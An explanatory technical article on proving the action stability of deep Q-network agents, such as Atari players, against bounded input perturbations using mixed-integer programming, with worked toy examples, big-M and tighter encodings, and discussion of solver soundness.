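# Checking the action stability of deep Q-networks with mixed-integer programming

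## What it means for a Q-network's action to be stable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a numerical reward and a new observation. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that scores every available action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. A neural network's output can change sharply after a very small change in its input, so a slight disturbance of the observation might make the agent choose a different action. For most DQNs, the question of whether this can happen can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, and a solver can in principle answer it with a proof.

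### The agent and its Q-values

The usual example is an agent that plays Atari 2600 games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a single network design on seven of these games from little more than the screen image and the score. A raw Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. They converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84, and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area.

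A single frame of Pong or Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The network therefore takes the last four processed frames as a stack. This stack is the agent's "observation" and contains 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224, numbers. The network has one output per valid action. Mnih and colleagues had between 4 and 18 outputs depending on the game, and 18 is the full set of joystick actions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

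Each output is a Q-value, an estimate of long-run reward. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity behind it as

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from observation s with action a,

where E is the average over whatever chance there is in the game and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning, the training method, rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: under the best possible play, the value of an action equals the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action at the next step. Training compares the network's estimate with that target, computed from transitions the agent has lived through, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. The result is still only an estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes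 the devices that keep DQN training from going astray as practical controls, with no general proof of convergence behind them.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent acts greedily, taking the action with the highest Q-value (the argmax action). During training it also takes some random actions to explore, and many evaluations keep a little of that randomness, but verification leaves it out. The agent of Mnih and colleagues chooses an action only on every k-th frame and repeats it on the frames in between, so a single altered choice lasts for several frames of play.

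### Perturbation sets, margins and stability

Proving anything about a "slight disturbance" requires defining it as a specific set of inputs. This perturbation set contains every input within a radius ε of a given input x₀. Distance is measured with a norm, such as the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change to any one pixel, or the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the perturbation radius is 0.1. Under ℓ∞, each pixel's value can vary independently between 0.4 and 0.6, so the perturbation set is a square. Under ℓ1, the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most 0.1, so the set is a diamond inside that square, with half its area. The image (0.58, 0.58) is in the square but outside the diamond, because its changes add up to 0.16.

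The difference between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms is small with two pixels but much larger with the 28,224 in the stack. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lets every pixel value shift by up to 0.1, for a total change of about 2,822. An ℓ1 radius of 0.1 limits the total change to 0.1, so if one pixel shifts by that amount, no other can change. A radius therefore means very little unless the norm is also given.

Both sets have flat sides, so linear inequalities can describe them exactly, as the solvers discussed below require. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that these two norms are the common choices for this reason. The ℓ2 norm, which measures straight-line distance, gives a round set instead. A verifier can also exclude inputs that could never occur. For example, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer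 Programming*, keep only perturbed images whose pixels stay within the valid range.

A toy Q-network scores two actions on the two-pixel image, left as x₁ + 0.15 and right as x₂. On the undisturbed image, left scores 0.65 and right scores 0.5, so the agent goes left. The chosen action's margin over a rival is its Q-value minus the rival's, here 0.15, and each rival has its own margin. The choice has action stability over a perturbation set when every margin stays above zero at every input in the set, so the argmax action never changes.

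In the toy network the margin is x₁ + 0.15 − x₂. Within the square, the margin is smallest when the first pixel drops to 0.4 and the second rises to 0.6. Left then scores 0.55 and right scores 0.60, so the agent goes right and the original action is unstable. Within the diamond, the margin can fall by at most 0.1, to 0.05, so left stays ahead and the action is stable. Stability can therefore depend on the norm, even for the same network, image and radius.

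Most of this carries over from image classifiers, where the largest output decides the label. But robustness proofs for classifiers usually concern the correct label, and Everett and colleagues stress that an agent's observation doesn't come with a correct action. Action stability instead refers to the action the network picked on the clean input, so a poor action can also be stable.

### The verification question, and why testing cannot settle it

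Write F for the network, X for the perturbation set and Y for the set of desired outputs. Verification asks whether

x ∈ X implies F(x) ∈ Y,

that is, whether every input in X keeps the output in Y. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Deep Binary Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Verification*, apply this general form to Q-networks. Their X is a perturbation set around a game observation, and their Y holds all outputs in which the originally chosen action still scores strictly higher than each rival. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y, like the image (0.4, 0.6) above. Because the inequality is strict, a tie also counts as a failure. (Notation varies between papers. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use Y for the *unsafe* outputs, which reverses the sense of every formula.)

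A verifier can also estimate how large a disturbance can be without changing the chosen action. If it can determine whether the action is stable within any given radius, a binary search over radii converges on the distance to the nearest counterexample.

The obvious alternative, trying many randomly disturbed images to see whether the action changes, covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. The perturbation set is infinite, and even if each of the 28,224 numbers could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power 28,224 combinations, a figure with nearly 8,500 digits. Lazarus and Kochenderfer rightly call the result of such testing a statistical assessment.

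Smarter tests actively search for a counterexample. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, starts somewhere in the perturbation set, repeatedly nudges the input in a direction that should make the network's answer worse, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the set. PGD can prove that an action is unstable by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove that an action is stable. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much PGD can miss by running it and an exact solver on the same classifiers of handwritten digits. On one network, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, PGD produced a wrong answer for 39.22% of test images and the exact solver for 48.98%. At a radius of 0.1, the gap on a network of the same design was much smaller, 4.11% against 4.38%.

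In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained 26 small classifiers to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. This produced 206 planted counterexamples that neither PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, nor a second suite of attacks found. The inputs were tiny, either ten numbers or images of five by five pixels. On the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly, so the pockets of error were very thin. Ordinary training does not aim to hide errors, so the experiment does not show how common such pockets are in a normal Q-network. It does show that a long, competent search can miss a counterexample that exists.

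Ideally, a verifier is both sound and complete. A *sound* verifier reports that a property holds only if it does. A *complete* verifier, as Liu and colleagues define it, never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only if there is one. Some methods give up completeness for speed. They analyze a set of outputs somewhat larger than the true one, so they cannot determine whether a bad output in the larger set is real. Complete methods avoid this problem but may take a very long time. Tjeng and colleagues observe that, under a time limit, complete methods behave like incomplete ones and leave some questions undecided. A decision that a verifier fails to certify within thirty minutes may be unstable, or it may be stable but hard to prove so.

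A verifier's implementation can also be unsound even when its method is sound in theory. When Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou each certified some false properties. The first two relied on the same library for computing bounds, which assumed without warning that the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed this once they had the test cases. The cause in Marabou remained unknown. The field's annual competition has since adopted the idea. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a set of problems that all have counterexamples, so any "verified" result points to a likely bug.

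### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and bounds

A linear program (LP) minimizes or maximizes a linear expression whose variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Solvers routinely handle very large LPs. A Q-network cannot be written directly as an LP because its hidden units typically apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function is linear on either side of zero but has a bend there.

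A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A binary variable, restricted to 0 or 1, can record which side of the bend a unit is on, and with enough of these variables a MIP can represent the whole network exactly. To verify stability, the solver searches for a counterexample. The constraints describe the perturbation set, the network, and the condition that some other action has a higher Q-value than the chosen one. Any values that satisfy all the constraints contain a counterexample, and the choice is stable if the solver proves that no such values exist. Alternatively, the solver can compute the smallest margin over the set, and the choice is stable if that margin is positive.

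Whole-number requirements make the problem hard, so solvers begin by dropping them. In the resulting LP relaxation, a binary variable may take any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.3, which corresponds to no real state of the unit. The relaxation keeps every solution to the original problem and adds many that are not real solutions, so its smallest margin is less than or equal to the true one. If the relaxed margin is positive, the true margin is too, and the proof is finished.

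The smallest margin in the relaxation is often not positive, and the solver then uses branch and bound. Suppose the smallest margin is −0.02. The solver picks one binary variable and solves two new relaxations, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. If the first gives 0.03, no counterexample can exist on that branch, and the solver discards it. If the second gives −0.01, the solver picks another variable on that branch and splits again. The search ends when the solver has discarded every branch or found a real counterexample, which is a solution where every binary variable is 0 or 1 and the margin is zero or less. Each node of this tree requires solving one linear program, and in the worst case the number of nodes doubles with every binary variable. Marzari and colleagues also describe a variant that splits the input region into smaller pieces instead of branching on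 the units.

How much splitting the solver needs depends heavily on the limits established beforehand for each unit's input. Interval arithmetic finds such limits with the least computation, by carrying a guaranteed lower and upper limit for every number through the network, layer by layer. If both pixels range from 0.4 to 0.6, a unit that receives x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 gets a value between 0.3 and 0.7, so it is on for every input in the set and needs no binary variable. A unit that receives x₁ − x₂ gets a value between −0.2 and 0.2, so it can be on or off and is called an unstable neuron.

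Interval bounds are sound but can be very loose, because they don't account for two quantities depending on the same pixel. If right scores x₁ instead of x₂ in the toy network, left's score is 0.15 higher than right's on every possible image. But interval arithmetic puts left between 0.55 and 0.75 and right between 0.4 and 0.6, and because these ranges overlap, the method cannot certify the choice. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer. Solving a linear program for each bound gives tighter limits but takes more computation, so Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use linear programs only for the units where a tighter limit could still help.

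### One decision and a whole episode

Action stability is a property of a single decision. In Marzari and colleagues' terms, checking it is step-wise verification, which examines one evaluation of the policy and ignores what happens next. Multi-step verification checks whether the agent and its environment together can ever reach an unsafe state. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead. The step-wise property is that no sensor error within the stated bound makes the robot choose "forward". The multi-step property is that no path from a given set of starting positions ends in a collision.

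An agent's actions affect its later observations, and according to the survey, a policy that is locally robust at every step can still fail over a long run as errors compound. An unstable choice is also not always dangerous. If two actions have almost equal Q-values and the estimates are accurate, a disturbance that swaps them barely affects the agent's expected reward, but at other points in the same game one wrong move may lose a life. For this reason, some methods, such as those behind *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), guarantee a lower bound on the expected total reward without requiring each action to stay the same.

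Proofs about whole trajectories need a model of the environment as well as the network, and the computation they require grows quickly with the number of steps. Step-wise verification covers less, but it has the field's most mature tools.

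## Encoding the argmax action with binary variables

To search for a counterexample, the solver needs linear constraints that describe a change of action. Let c be the action chosen on the clean input, and let Q_c and Q_j be the Q-values of c and a rival action j. A failure is an input at which Q_j is at least as large as Q_c for some rival j. This condition is difficult to encode because all the constraints in a linear program must hold, but a failure requires only one of these inequalities to hold.

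### Which set holds the disjunction

An output is stable when Q_c > Q_j for every rival action j. Each inequality defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, and the stable outputs form the intersection of these half-spaces. This intersection is convex, so the straight line between any two stable outputs contains only stable outputs. A linear program can include this conjunction of inequalities directly as constraints, except that they must be non-strict.

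A failure occurs when the Q-value of at least one other action reaches or exceeds that of the original action. This condition is a disjunction, so the failures form a union of half-spaces, which is not convex when there are two or more other actions. Suppose there are three actions and the agent originally chose action 1. The outputs (1.0, 1.2, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.2, 1.2) are both failures, the first because of action 2 and the second because of action 3. Their midpoint, (1.0, 0.7, 0.7), is not a failure because action 1 has the highest Q-value. Any list of linear inequalities on the Q-values that admits both failures also admits this midpoint.

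The desired set Y, which contains the stable outputs, is a conjunction of half-spaces, and its complement, the set of failures, is a disjunction. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) introduced their verification method in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* and later used it on Atari agents. Both papers wrongly claim that a single linear program can't encode Y because the maximum requires a disjunction, though they correctly have the solver search the complement. The methods paper also describes the complement as another polyhedron (a region bounded by flat faces, and therefore convex), which is true only when there is a single rival action. These are slips of wording, and the binary variables that both papers add are still the right remedy.

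For the optimization version of the search, call Q_j − Q_c the *lead* of rival j, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Finding the smallest margin then means finding the largest lead:

max over inputs x of ( max over rivals j of Q_j(x) − Q_c(x) ).

The choice is stable if the result is negative. Here the solver searches over observations, while the actions are a short fixed list. In *CAQL*, Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019) instead fix the observation and use a MIP to find the best action in a continuous range, such as the forces on a robot's joints. With a finite set of actions, as they note, the agent can compare all the Q-values, so a DQN does not need a MIP to choose an action.

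### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has one input number s, two hidden ReLU units and three actions.

h₁ = max(0, s), h₂ = max(0, s − 1)

Q₁ = h₁ + 0.5, Q₂ = 2h₂ + 1, Q₃ = 2 − h₁

The clean input is s = 1, where action 1 wins with 1.5 against 1.0 for each rival.

| s | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | action 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | action 3 |
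| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 | actions 1 and 3 tie |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | action 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | action 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | action 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | actions 1 and 2 tie |

At radius 0.2, s lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ always equals s. Action 2's lead over action 1 is 2h₂ + 0.5 − s. It falls until s reaches 1 and then rises, so it is largest at the two ends, where it equals −0.3. Action 3's lead over action 1 is 1.5 − 2s, which is largest at s = 0.8, where it equals −0.1. Both leads stay negative, so action 1 is stable. At radius 0.3, the set includes the counterexample s = 0.7, where action 3 scores 1.3 and action 1 scores 1.2.

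A real Q-network has too many inputs and units to inspect this way, but the encodings below let a solver find the same answers.

### Selectors and big-M constraints

The most direct encoding gives each rival j a binary variable d_j, its selector, and adds these constraints:

Q_j ≥ Q_c − M_j(1 − d_j) for every rival j,

with the selectors adding up to 1. If d_j is 1, the last term vanishes and rival j has to score at least as much as the chosen action. If d_j is 0, the requirement drops by the constant M_j, and a large enough M_j makes it true for every input in the set. This is a big-M constraint. Since exactly one selector equals 1, any solution names a rival that has caught up. Other rivals may have caught up too, because a selector of 0 imposes nothing on its rival.

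M_j must be at least as large as the chosen action's maximum margin over rival j. A safe value is the upper bound on Q_c minus the lower bound on Q_j. In the example at radius 0.2, Q₁ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, Q₂ between 1.0 and 1.4, and Q₃ between 0.8 and 1.2. This gives M₂ = 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7 and M₃ = 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9.

A constant that is too small makes the verifier unsound. At radius 0.3, for example, s = 0.7 is a real counterexample with d₃ = 1 and d₂ = 0. Action 2 trails by 0.2 there, so its constraint holds only if M₂ is at least 0.2. With M₂ = 0.1, the solver would discard the counterexample even though it does not involve action 2, and would certify an unstable choice.

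A constant larger than necessary weakens the LP relaxation. In the relaxation, both selectors can be 0.5, so each rival's Q-value only has to come within half its constant of the chosen action's. At radius 0.2 and s = 0.8, Q₁ is 1.3. Action 2 has to reach 1.3 − 0.35 = 0.95 and scores 1.0. Action 3 has to reach 1.3 − 0.45 = 0.85 and scores 1.2. The relaxation therefore has a solution even though no counterexample exists, and the solver has to branch.

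The solver branches on the selectors d₂ and d₃. Setting d₂ = 1 requires action 2's Q-value to be at least action 1's. The unit h₂ bends inside the perturbation set, so it has its own binary variable, but the solver can leave that variable relaxed. Under the relaxation, h₂ is at most (s − 0.8)/2, and even at that value action 2's Q-value is 0.3 below action 1's for every s. Setting d₃ = 1 requires action 3's Q-value to be at least action 1's, which happens only when s ≤ 0.75, outside the perturbation set. Both branches are infeasible, so the solver has proved stability with three linear programs.

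The weakness grows with the number of rivals. Suppose that K rivals all trail at some input, and let g_j be the margin over rival j there. Its constraint then allows d_j to be at most 1 − g_j/M_j. The selectors can add up to 1 as long as these limits add up to at least 1, which means that the relaxation accepts the input whenever

g₁/M₁ + g₂/M₂ + … + g_K/M_K ≤ K − 1.

With one rival, the relaxed condition still rejects every input at which the chosen action is ahead. For an Atari agent with all 18 joystick actions, the chosen action has 17 rivals, and the relaxation rejects an input only if the rivals trail on average by more than 16/17, or 94%, of their constants. The constraints therefore exclude almost nothing until the solver branches on the selectors.

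The choice between actions adds a moderate factor to the work. Fixing which rival action's Q-value must match or exceed the original action's removes the disjunction, so branching on the selectors first creates at most 17 cases. Each uncertain hidden unit can double the number of cases, so most of the difficulty of verifying a large Q-network comes from its hidden layers.

### A variable for the best rival

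Instead of comparing each rival with the chosen action, a program can first compute the best rival's score and then make a single comparison. Lazarus and Kochenderfer give a general block of constraints for a maximum, which can be applied to the rivals' Q-values. A new variable t stands for the largest of them:

t ≥ Q_j for every rival j,

t ≤ Q_j + (1 − d_j)(U_j − l_j) for every rival j,

again with the selectors adding up to 1. Here l_j is the lower limit on Q_j, and U_j is the highest upper limit among the *other* rivals. The first line keeps t from falling below any rival. The second keeps t from rising above the selected one, so t has to equal the selected rival's score, and the selected rival has to be the best. The failure condition is then t ≥ Q_c.

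This program is closely related to the one with selectors alone. Together, Q_c ≤ t and t ≤ Q_j + (1 − d_j)(U_j − l_j) imply Q_c ≤ Q_j + (1 − d_j)(U_j − l_j), which is the earlier big-M constraint with U_j − l_j in place of M_j. The constraint t ≥ Q_j only makes the selector pick the best rival instead of any rival whose value is at least Q_c, and a search for counterexamples does not need it.

However, the constants can make a large difference. In the example at radius 0.2, they are 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 for action 2 and 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 for action 3, down from 0.7 and 0.9. Whatever the value of the selectors, action 2's score must now be within 0.2 of action 1's. The gap is never less than 0.3, so the first relaxation has no solution and the solver finishes without branching. The smaller constants are valid because in any counterexample, some rival scores at least Q_c. The constraints therefore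 don't have to allow for inputs where the chosen action scores 1.7, since no rival can score above 1.4. The same reasoning justifies using these constants in the plain selector version.

A verifier can sometimes rule out a rival action before building the program. In this set, action 3 scores at most 1.2 and action 1 scores at least 1.3, so action 3 cannot outscore action 1 and needs neither a selector nor a constraint. Action 2 is then the only rival, so there is no disjunction to encode.

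### One program per rival

The solver can also reverse the order of the two maximizations, over inputs and over rivals, by maximizing Q_j − Q_c over the perturbation set separately for each rival j. Each of these programs has a linear objective and no selectors. In the example, the two relaxations give −0.3 and −0.1, which happen to be exact, so no branching is needed. The programs can run in parallel, and the search can stop as soon as one finds a lead of zero or more. But each program contains the entire network, so for an agent with 18 actions the solver may have to explore the same hidden units up to 17 times.

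Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, compare this approach with a joint program for classifiers whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. Their joint program has no big-M constants in its treatment of the rivals. It maximizes the sum of each rival's lead times its selector, and since only one selector is 1, the sum equals the selected rival's lead. A selector times a lead is a product of variables, though, and a linear program can't contain one. The lead is a weighted sum of the last hidden units plus a constant, so it is enough to handle the product of the selector d_j with each unit x_i. Kim and Luedtke introduce a variable v_ji for every such product and require

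v_j1, v_j2, … to lie between 0 and d_j for every rival j,

v_1i + v_2i + … = x_i for every unit i, summing over the rivals.

If rival 5's selector is 1, the first condition forces the products for all other rivals to zero. The second condition then makes each of rival 5's products equal to the corresponding unit.

The joint program lets the solver reuse information about the hidden layers across all rivals, and it was usually the faster of the two in Kim and Luedtke's tests. It is also larger, because it needs a product variable for each pairing of a rival with a unit in the last hidden layer. A digit classifier with 9 rivals and 100 such units needs 900 product variables. The DQN design that Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained has 512 such units, so it would need 8,704 with 17 rivals. The DQN's units output any non-negative number instead of 0 or 1, but the construction still works if the limits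 on each product are the unit's lower and upper limits multiplied by the selector.

### Tighter constraints for a maximum

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, studied how tight a relaxation can be for the maximum of several affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant) over a polyhedron. The last step of a Q-network fits this setting well because each rival action's lead is an affine function of the last hidden layer, and verified limits on the hidden units confine their values to a box.

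The convex hull of the maximum's graph is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. A formulation is *sharp* if its LP relaxation, projected onto the inputs and the maximum, is exactly this set. It is *ideal* if the binary variables take integer values at every corner of the relaxation. Every ideal formulation is sharp, but the converse is false. A *hereditarily sharp* formulation stays sharp when the solver fixes some of the binary variables during branch and bound.

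One ideal formulation makes a separate copy of the inputs for each function. The selector scales the copy, and further constraints confine it to the region where its function is the largest. Kim and Luedtke's product variables are also copies of this kind, but they are not confined to a region. Anderson and colleagues warn that such enlarged programs can perform badly in practice despite their tight relaxations, and they look for constraints that give the same tightness without copies.

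Write rival k's lead as w_k·h + b_k, where h is the vector of last-layer values. For each pair of rivals l and k, let N(l, k) be the largest value of (w_k − w_l)·h over the box. The computation is short, because each unit can be set separately to whichever of its limits gives the larger contribution. With y for the largest lead, the constraints are

y ≤ w_l·h + (N(l, 1) + b₁)d₁ + (N(l, 2) + b₂)d₂ + … for every rival l,

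together with y ≥ w_k·h + b_k for every k and selectors that add up to 1. When rival k is selected, the constraint for l = k reduces to y ≤ w_k·h + b_k, because N(k, k) is zero. The constraints for the other rivals leave just enough room for rival k to exceed them by as much as the box permits.

Anderson and colleagues compare these constants with those of Tjeng and colleagues, who subtract the lowest value of function l from the highest value that any other function can reach. Those two extremes may occur at different inputs. Suppose two rivals have leads of 5h and 5h + 0.1, where h ranges from 0 to 1. Using separate limits, the most the second can exceed the first is 5.1 − 0 = 5.1. Subtracting the functions before maximizing gives the true amount, 0.1. Rival actions in a Q-network plausibly share much of their scoring in this way, since they all respond to the same features of the game,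 and separate limits would then be very loose. In the three-action example, Q₂ depends only on h₂ and Q₃ only on h₁, so both methods give the 0.2 and 0.6 found above.

These constraints alone are valid but not always sharp. A hereditarily sharp formulation needs one inequality for every way of assigning a rival to each hidden unit, with each unit's weight taken from its assigned rival. For 17 rivals and 512 units, there are 17 to the power 512 assignments, a 630-digit number and far too many inequalities for any solver to load. But given a solution of the current relaxation, the most violated inequality can be found quickly, in time proportional to the number of units times the number of rivals once the weights are sorted. The solver can therefore start with the short list above and add only the inequalities that the relaxation's solution violates. When there are only two functions, the resulting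 formulation is ideal.

The theory covers one maximum at a time. Anderson and colleagues point out that combining ideal formulations does not make the formulation of the whole network ideal, and the box around the last hidden layer does not capture the dependencies that earlier layers create between its units. Their experiments tested constraints for ReLU units on digit classifiers, with one randomly chosen wrong label per image, so their programs had no maximum over rival labels. How much the tighter version would save on a network with 18 actions remains unmeasured.

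### Ties and solver tolerance

In the example, a radius of exactly 0.25 includes s = 0.75, where actions 1 and 3 both score 1.25. This tie is a failure under the strict rule of Lazarus and Kochenderfer. Kim and Luedtke count an input as misclassified only if another class scores strictly higher, so this tie passes under their rule. The agent keeps action 1 if its code resolves ties in favor of the lower-numbered action, and switches to action 3 if it favors the higher-numbered one. A certificate under the strict rule holds however the code resolves ties, but one that tolerates ties guarantees an unchanged action only if the code resolves every tie in favor of the original choice.

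The strict rule also works better with MIP solvers. If the desired outputs satisfy Q_c > Q_j, the failures satisfy Q_j ≥ Q_c, which can be written directly as a MIP constraint. Under the other convention, a failure is a strict inequality, which solvers can't impose directly. Kim and Luedtke avoid this problem by maximizing the lead and checking its sign. The solver can stop once it finds a positive lead or proves that none exists, without computing the exact maximum.

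For ordinary networks, ties occur only on a thin boundary, so the choice of rule rarely matters. It matters more for the binarized networks in Kim and Luedtke's study. Their output weights are −1, 0 or 1 and their biases are whole numbers, so every score is a whole number and two classes can easily tie. On such a network, "strictly higher" means "higher by at least 1", which a solver can impose exactly.

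Solvers work with rounded numbers and accept small constraint violations, and large constants magnify these errors. A typical solver treats a selector of 0.99999 as 1. With M₃ = 10,000, the term M₃(1 − d₃) is then 0.1 instead of 0, so action 3 can satisfy the constraint with a value that is 0.1 too low. At radius 0.2, its value at s = 0.8 is exactly this far below action 1's, so the solver could report a false counterexample there. Running the network on the reported input exposes the error, since action 1 still has the higher value, 1.3 against 1.2.

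Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because a false certificate comes with no input to check. The program models the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and rounding can erase a margin of a billionth. Lazarus and Kochenderfer, citing Jia and Rinard, acknowledge that a network with floating-point parameters may be unsafe even after verification. A cautious verifier can require the smallest margin to exceed a threshold well above the numerical error, and treat anything between zero and the threshold as undecided.

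### Other properties of the chosen action

A user might want to prove conditions other than stability, and a small change in the condition can remove the disjunction or enlarge it. For example, the robot of Marzari and colleagues must never choose "forward" but may switch freely between left and right. It fails when forward scores at least as high as left *and* at least as high as right. This is a conjunction, so the solver can search for a failure using plain inequalities, without selectors. The desired set contains the "or", since it's enough for either left or right to beat forward. The remark that the desired outputs require a disjunction would therefore be correct for this property.

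The set of violations is easy to confuse with the set of safe outputs. Marzari and colleagues use Y for the violations elsewhere, but in this example they define it as the safe condition, that the larger of the Q-values for left and right exceeds the Q-value for forward. A solver that treated this Y as the set of violations would report a violation whenever the robot avoided the obstacle.

More generally, a user can specify a set of allowed actions and ask for a proof that the agent never leaves it. This is useful when two joystick actions have the same effect in a game, so that a swap between them is harmless. A failure occurs when some forbidden action scores at least as high as every allowed one, which is a disjunction of conjunctions. The encoding gives each forbidden action b one selector, which controls a whole group of constraints:

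Q_b ≥ Q_a − M_ba(1 − d_b) for every allowed action a,

with the selectors of the forbidden actions adding up to 1. There is no need to compare forbidden actions with each other, because if any of them matches all the allowed ones, the best forbidden action does too. Action stability is the special case with one allowed action, and "never take action a" is the special case with one forbidden action. For an agent with 18 actions, the sizes are as follows.

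| Property | Selectors | Comparisons between Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chosen action | 17 | 17 |
| Never take one given action | 0 | 17 |
| Stay within 6 allowed actions | 12 | 72 |

The three-action network shows how much the result can depend on the property being checked. At radius 0.3, action 1 is unstable, but the agent never takes action 2 because its score is at least 0.2 below that of action 1 throughout the set. At radius 0.5, actions 1 and 2 tie at both ends of the set. The tie at s = 0.5 doesn't matter because action 3 scores higher than both. At s = 1.5, actions 1 and 2 tie for the highest score, so the property that the agent never takes action 2 fails under the strict rule.

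## Encoding the hidden layers and the growth of the search

The constraints on the Q-values are useful only if the program also relates those Q-values to the image, so it encodes every layer of the network as a set of constraints. Some layers add only linear equations, while others add a binary variable for each unit.

### Layers that stay linear

A fully connected unit first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. The weights are fixed, so this is one linear equation. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and computes such a sum at every position. The program contains one equation for each filter at each position, with zero weights for everything outside the filter's window.

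In the DQN that Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained, a first-layer filter covers 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames, so each unit depends on 256 of the 28,224 inputs. The network stores a filter's weights once and reuses them at every position, but the mixed-integer program has to repeat them in the equation for each position. With six actions, the network has about 1.7 million weights, and its equations have about 9.3 million nonzero coefficients.

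Batch normalization, which many networks use to keep values in a convenient range, rescales a unit's value y to

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ.

During training, μ and σ track the mean and standard deviation of y, and the network learns α and γ. Afterwards all four are constants, so the formula is linear in y. With μ = 3, σ = 2, α = 4 and γ = 1, for example, it becomes z = 2y − 5. Tjeng and colleagues point out that average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are also linear, as is dropout, which switches off random units only during training. Max-pooling layers would need the constraints for a maximum described above, but this DQN has none.

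### Four inequalities for each ReLU

Let x be a unit's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU, and let y = max(0, x) be its output. Suppose that x lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. Both Tjeng and colleagues and Lazarus and Kochenderfer encode the unit with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

y ≥ x

y ≥ 0

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 turns the unit on. The inequality y ≤ x − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. Since y ≥ 0, x cannot be negative. The inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ u, which already holds.

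Setting a = 0 turns the unit off. The constraint y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, so y is zero, and y ≥ x then means that x cannot be positive. The inequality with l becomes y ≤ x − l, which holds because x is never below l. When x is zero, a can take either value, and the output is the same.

In the LP relaxation, a can be a fraction, and eliminating it leaves

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which is a straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together with y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, it confines x and y to a triangle. In the three-action network above, h₂ has the pre-activation s − 1, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2 at radius 0.2. The formula then gives the limit used there, h₂ ≤ (s − 0.8)/2. At s = 1, the unit's true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.1.

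This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. But x is a weighted sum of earlier units that have their own limits, and Tjeng and colleagues note that adding inequalities based on those limits can tighten the relaxation.

### Sign units in binarized networks

Binarized networks replace most ReLUs with the sign function, which outputs +1 if its input is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. Lazarus and Kochenderfer encode z = sign(x) with a binary variable β:

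z = 1 − 2β

x ≥ l·β

x ≤ u(1 − β)

If β is 0, the output is 1 and x cannot be negative. If β is 1, the output is −1 and x cannot be positive. (One line in their paper gives the output for negative inputs as 0, but the constraints correctly use −1.)

When x is exactly zero, the constraints allow both values of β, so the solver can choose an output of −1 where the network would output +1. Suppose the chosen action scores 2z and the only other action always scores 0. If x is 0, the network outputs z = 1 and the chosen action scores 2. The solver can instead set z = −1, which gives the chosen action a score of −2, and report a false counterexample.

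The encoding is still sound, because the network's real behavior is always among the solutions. But Lazarus and Kochenderfer's claim that any feasible solution disproves the property is too strong. A verifier should run the network on the reported input and, if the action has not changed, exclude that solution and continue the search.

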